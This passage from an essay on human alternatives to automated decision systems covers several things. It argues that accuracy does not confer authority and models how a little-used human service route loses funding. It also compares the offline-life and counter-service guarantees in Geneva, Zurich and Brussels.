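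### Why better decisions don't confer authority

If a private company could calculate everyone's income tax more accurately than the tax office does, it would still have no right to collect the tax. Likewise, giving sensible instructions doesn't give Lazar's litter constables the right to enforce them. A critic of AI-run systems can therefore accept everything Huq and Lobel say about accuracy and still ask who authorised the system.

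This reply is weaker against Huq, because he doesn't claim that accuracy creates authority. He writes about governments, and a benefits office with a democratic mandate already has authority over benefits. Software that reduces the office's mistakes helps it use that authority better. The reply is stronger against a credit agency that cites its low error rate when people ask what entitles it to decide who can rent a home.

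Accuracy also has to be measured against a goal. Software may predict very well which tenants will pay late, but a housing association might care more about which applicants will be homeless without a flat. Someone has to choose the goal, and testing the software's accuracy can't settle who that should be. Lobel writes of agreed goals, but people often disagree about the goal.

Who suffers from a mistake also matters. A borrower who prefers a loan officer slightly more likely to refuse her wrongly bears most of the loss herself, so it seems reasonable to let her take the risk. But a defendant who prefers a less accurate judge may put other people in danger. Accuracy is therefore a good reason to deny a human alternative to some people, but not to everyone.

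### What a human route costs when few people use it

A good human route may still disappear because too few people use it. In this invented example, a public service spends £1 million a year on offices, phone lines and training for its human route, plus £20 for each case. Every user has one case a year. The cost of a case is £20 plus an equal share of the £1 million:

| People using the human route | Share of the fixed cost | Cost of each case | Total cost a year |
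|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | £10 | £30 | £3 million |
| 50,000 | £20 | £40 | £2 million |
| 20,000 | £50 | £70 | £1.4 million |
| 5,000 | £200 | £220 | £1.1 million |

When someone switches from the human route to the software, the service saves only £20, and the human route's fixed £1 million is spread over fewer people. The total bill falls, but the cost per case rises, so the route looks more wasteful. A finance director will probably question it at £220 a case, though nobody does at £30.

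Suppose the service then closes half its offices, which reduces the fixed cost to £500,000. Each of the 5,000 cases now costs £120. But people have to travel further and wait longer, so half of them switch to the software. With 2,500 users, a case costs £220 again, and the finance director can propose another round of closures.

The law still entitles everyone to deal with a person, but there may be only one office left, open on Tuesday mornings. The remaining staff see fewer unusual cases and may get worse at handling them. The people who switched to the software did nothing wrong, and most of them probably saved time, but together they made the human route harder to keep for those who can't use the software. This reverses Hirschman's example of the public school, since here the people who choose the machine weaken the service for those who stay with humans.

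Some laws make the decline easier to justify. Colorado requires human review only as far as it is commercially reasonable, and a company could cite the £220 as proof that review isn't reasonable. One remedy is to treat the £1 million as a cost of the whole service, which comes to £10 for each of the 100,000 users, whether or not they opt out. The same staff could also handle appeals against the software's decisions, so that they have enough work even when few people opt out.

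### Geneva's right to an offline life

Three places in Switzerland and Belgium have considered guaranteeing an alternative that doesn't depend on a computer. The strongest wording is in Article 21A of the *Constitution* of the République et canton de Genève. It gives everyone a right to digital integrity, which includes protection against abusive use of their data, security online, a right to be forgotten and a right to an offline life ("le droit à une vie hors ligne"). The cantonal parliament, the Grand Conseil de Genève, passed the text in September 2022 as the *Loi constitutionnelle modifiant la constitution de la République et canton de Genève* (2022), and about 94% of voters approved it in June 2023.

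A resident who lives offline could still have her case decided by a program, because the official she speaks to at a counter could type her situation into it. An earlier draft from the République et canton de Genève came closer to addressing this. It would have let the canton impose obligations by automatic decision only if the canton could explain and justify the result from end to end, but the adopted article has no such clause. The article binds public authorities but not private companies, and no published ruling seems to have used it to make an office keep a counter open.

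### Zurich's vote on digital integrity

A popular initiative in the canton of Zurich proposed a right to an offline life and a separate right not to be judged by a machine. The canton's government, the Regierungsrat des Kantons Zürich, opposed it in *Kantonale Volksinitiative «Für ein Grundrecht auf digitale Integrität»* (2024), arguing that the canton would have to maintain parallel infrastructure in almost every area. It could not estimate the cost reliably but expected it to be considerable. Existing online-only procedures, such as applications to the canton's lottery funds, would have become unlawful, and universities would have had to let students enrol offline.

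The government also thought that saving money would rarely justify restricting the new right. In the invented example, the service could not have closed its human route just because each case cost £220. This protection would have made the right valuable to people who need to be served at a counter, and it explains why the government found the right so expensive.

Its answer to the demand about machine judgement was weaker. It took the demand to mean a right to have a human involved in decisions that affect people's fundamental rights, and replied that the canton was already laying the groundwork by preparing a public register of its algorithmic systems. People can use a register to find out that a program exists, but not to have a person decide their case instead.

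The cantonal parliament rejected the initiative by 170 votes to 5 and backed a counter-proposal by 100 to 75, according to the University of Fribourg's *Kantonale Volksabstimmungen vom 30. November 2025* (2025). Voters rejected both, so neither right exists in Zurich's constitution. The government had proposed the register as part of a new law on information and data protection, which parliament passed by 153 votes to 24 in March 2026. It will probably take effect in mid-2027, according to datenrecht.ch's *Totalrevision des IDG verabschiedet* (2026).

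### Brussels's counters, phones and letters

Brussels has the most practical guarantee of the three. Legislation from early 2024 lets the region's public services go digital but requires them to keep a physical counter, a telephone service and contact by post. Farida Tahar, a member of the regional parliament, said in a speech published in Lire et Écrire's *Bruxelles numérique* (2024) that the first draft included none of these alternatives. She credited their addition to hundreds of associations that had campaigned for them.

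The final text still let a service replace the counter, phone or post with something else if the level of service was at least equivalent, and skip accessibility measures that would place a disproportionate burden on it. Several associations and two trade unions asked Belgium's Constitutional Court to strike down these provisions.

In September 2025 the court dismissed their challenge but gave them most of what they wanted. The Cour constitutionnelle's *Communiqué de presse, arrêt 126/2025* (2025) explains that any replacement must be non-digital, such as a mobile office, and at least as good. A service also can't use the disproportionate burden exception to abandon the three channels or their equivalent, so the operator in the invented example could not close its last office by citing the £220.

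The court interpreted the law without inspecting any counters, so its ruling doesn't establish how long people wait at them or how many staff they have. Like Geneva's article, the Brussels rules guarantee a person to talk to, but not necessarily one who makes the decision.

### A test for a real service

The White House blueprint asked for human alternatives that are timely, convenient, fair, effective and maintained for as long as the software is in use. Together with the evidence on reviewers, its criteria suggest seven questions that anyone could put to a bank, an employer or a benefits office:

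1. Can people find and choose the human route before the software decides?
2. Does the person decide without seeing the software's answer, and can she consider facts that the software lacks?
3. Can she change the outcome everywhere it matters, including in the software's records and in any penalty that has already followed?
4. Does the human route cost about the same, and does it finish before the delay does serious harm?
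5. Are its decisions about as accurate and fair as the software's, according to figures that outsiders can check?
6. Who pays for the route if most people stop using it, and can the operator close it to save money?
7. Do its staff follow rules made by someone with the right to make them, as Lazar's demand for a legitimate alternative requires?

A service that fails on the second or third question has no human alternative, even if its website promises one. The answer to the fourth depends on the person's circumstances. A three-week wait may be acceptable for a phone contract but useless to someone whose rent is due on Friday. The fifth will often go unanswered because operators don't publish the figures, but an operator should have to produce them if it wants to cite its customers' choices in its own defence.

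American airport face scans do fairly well on most of these questions, because the officer who takes over doesn't rely on the camera and the traveller pays nothing extra. They are weak on the first question, as the survey of travellers showed.
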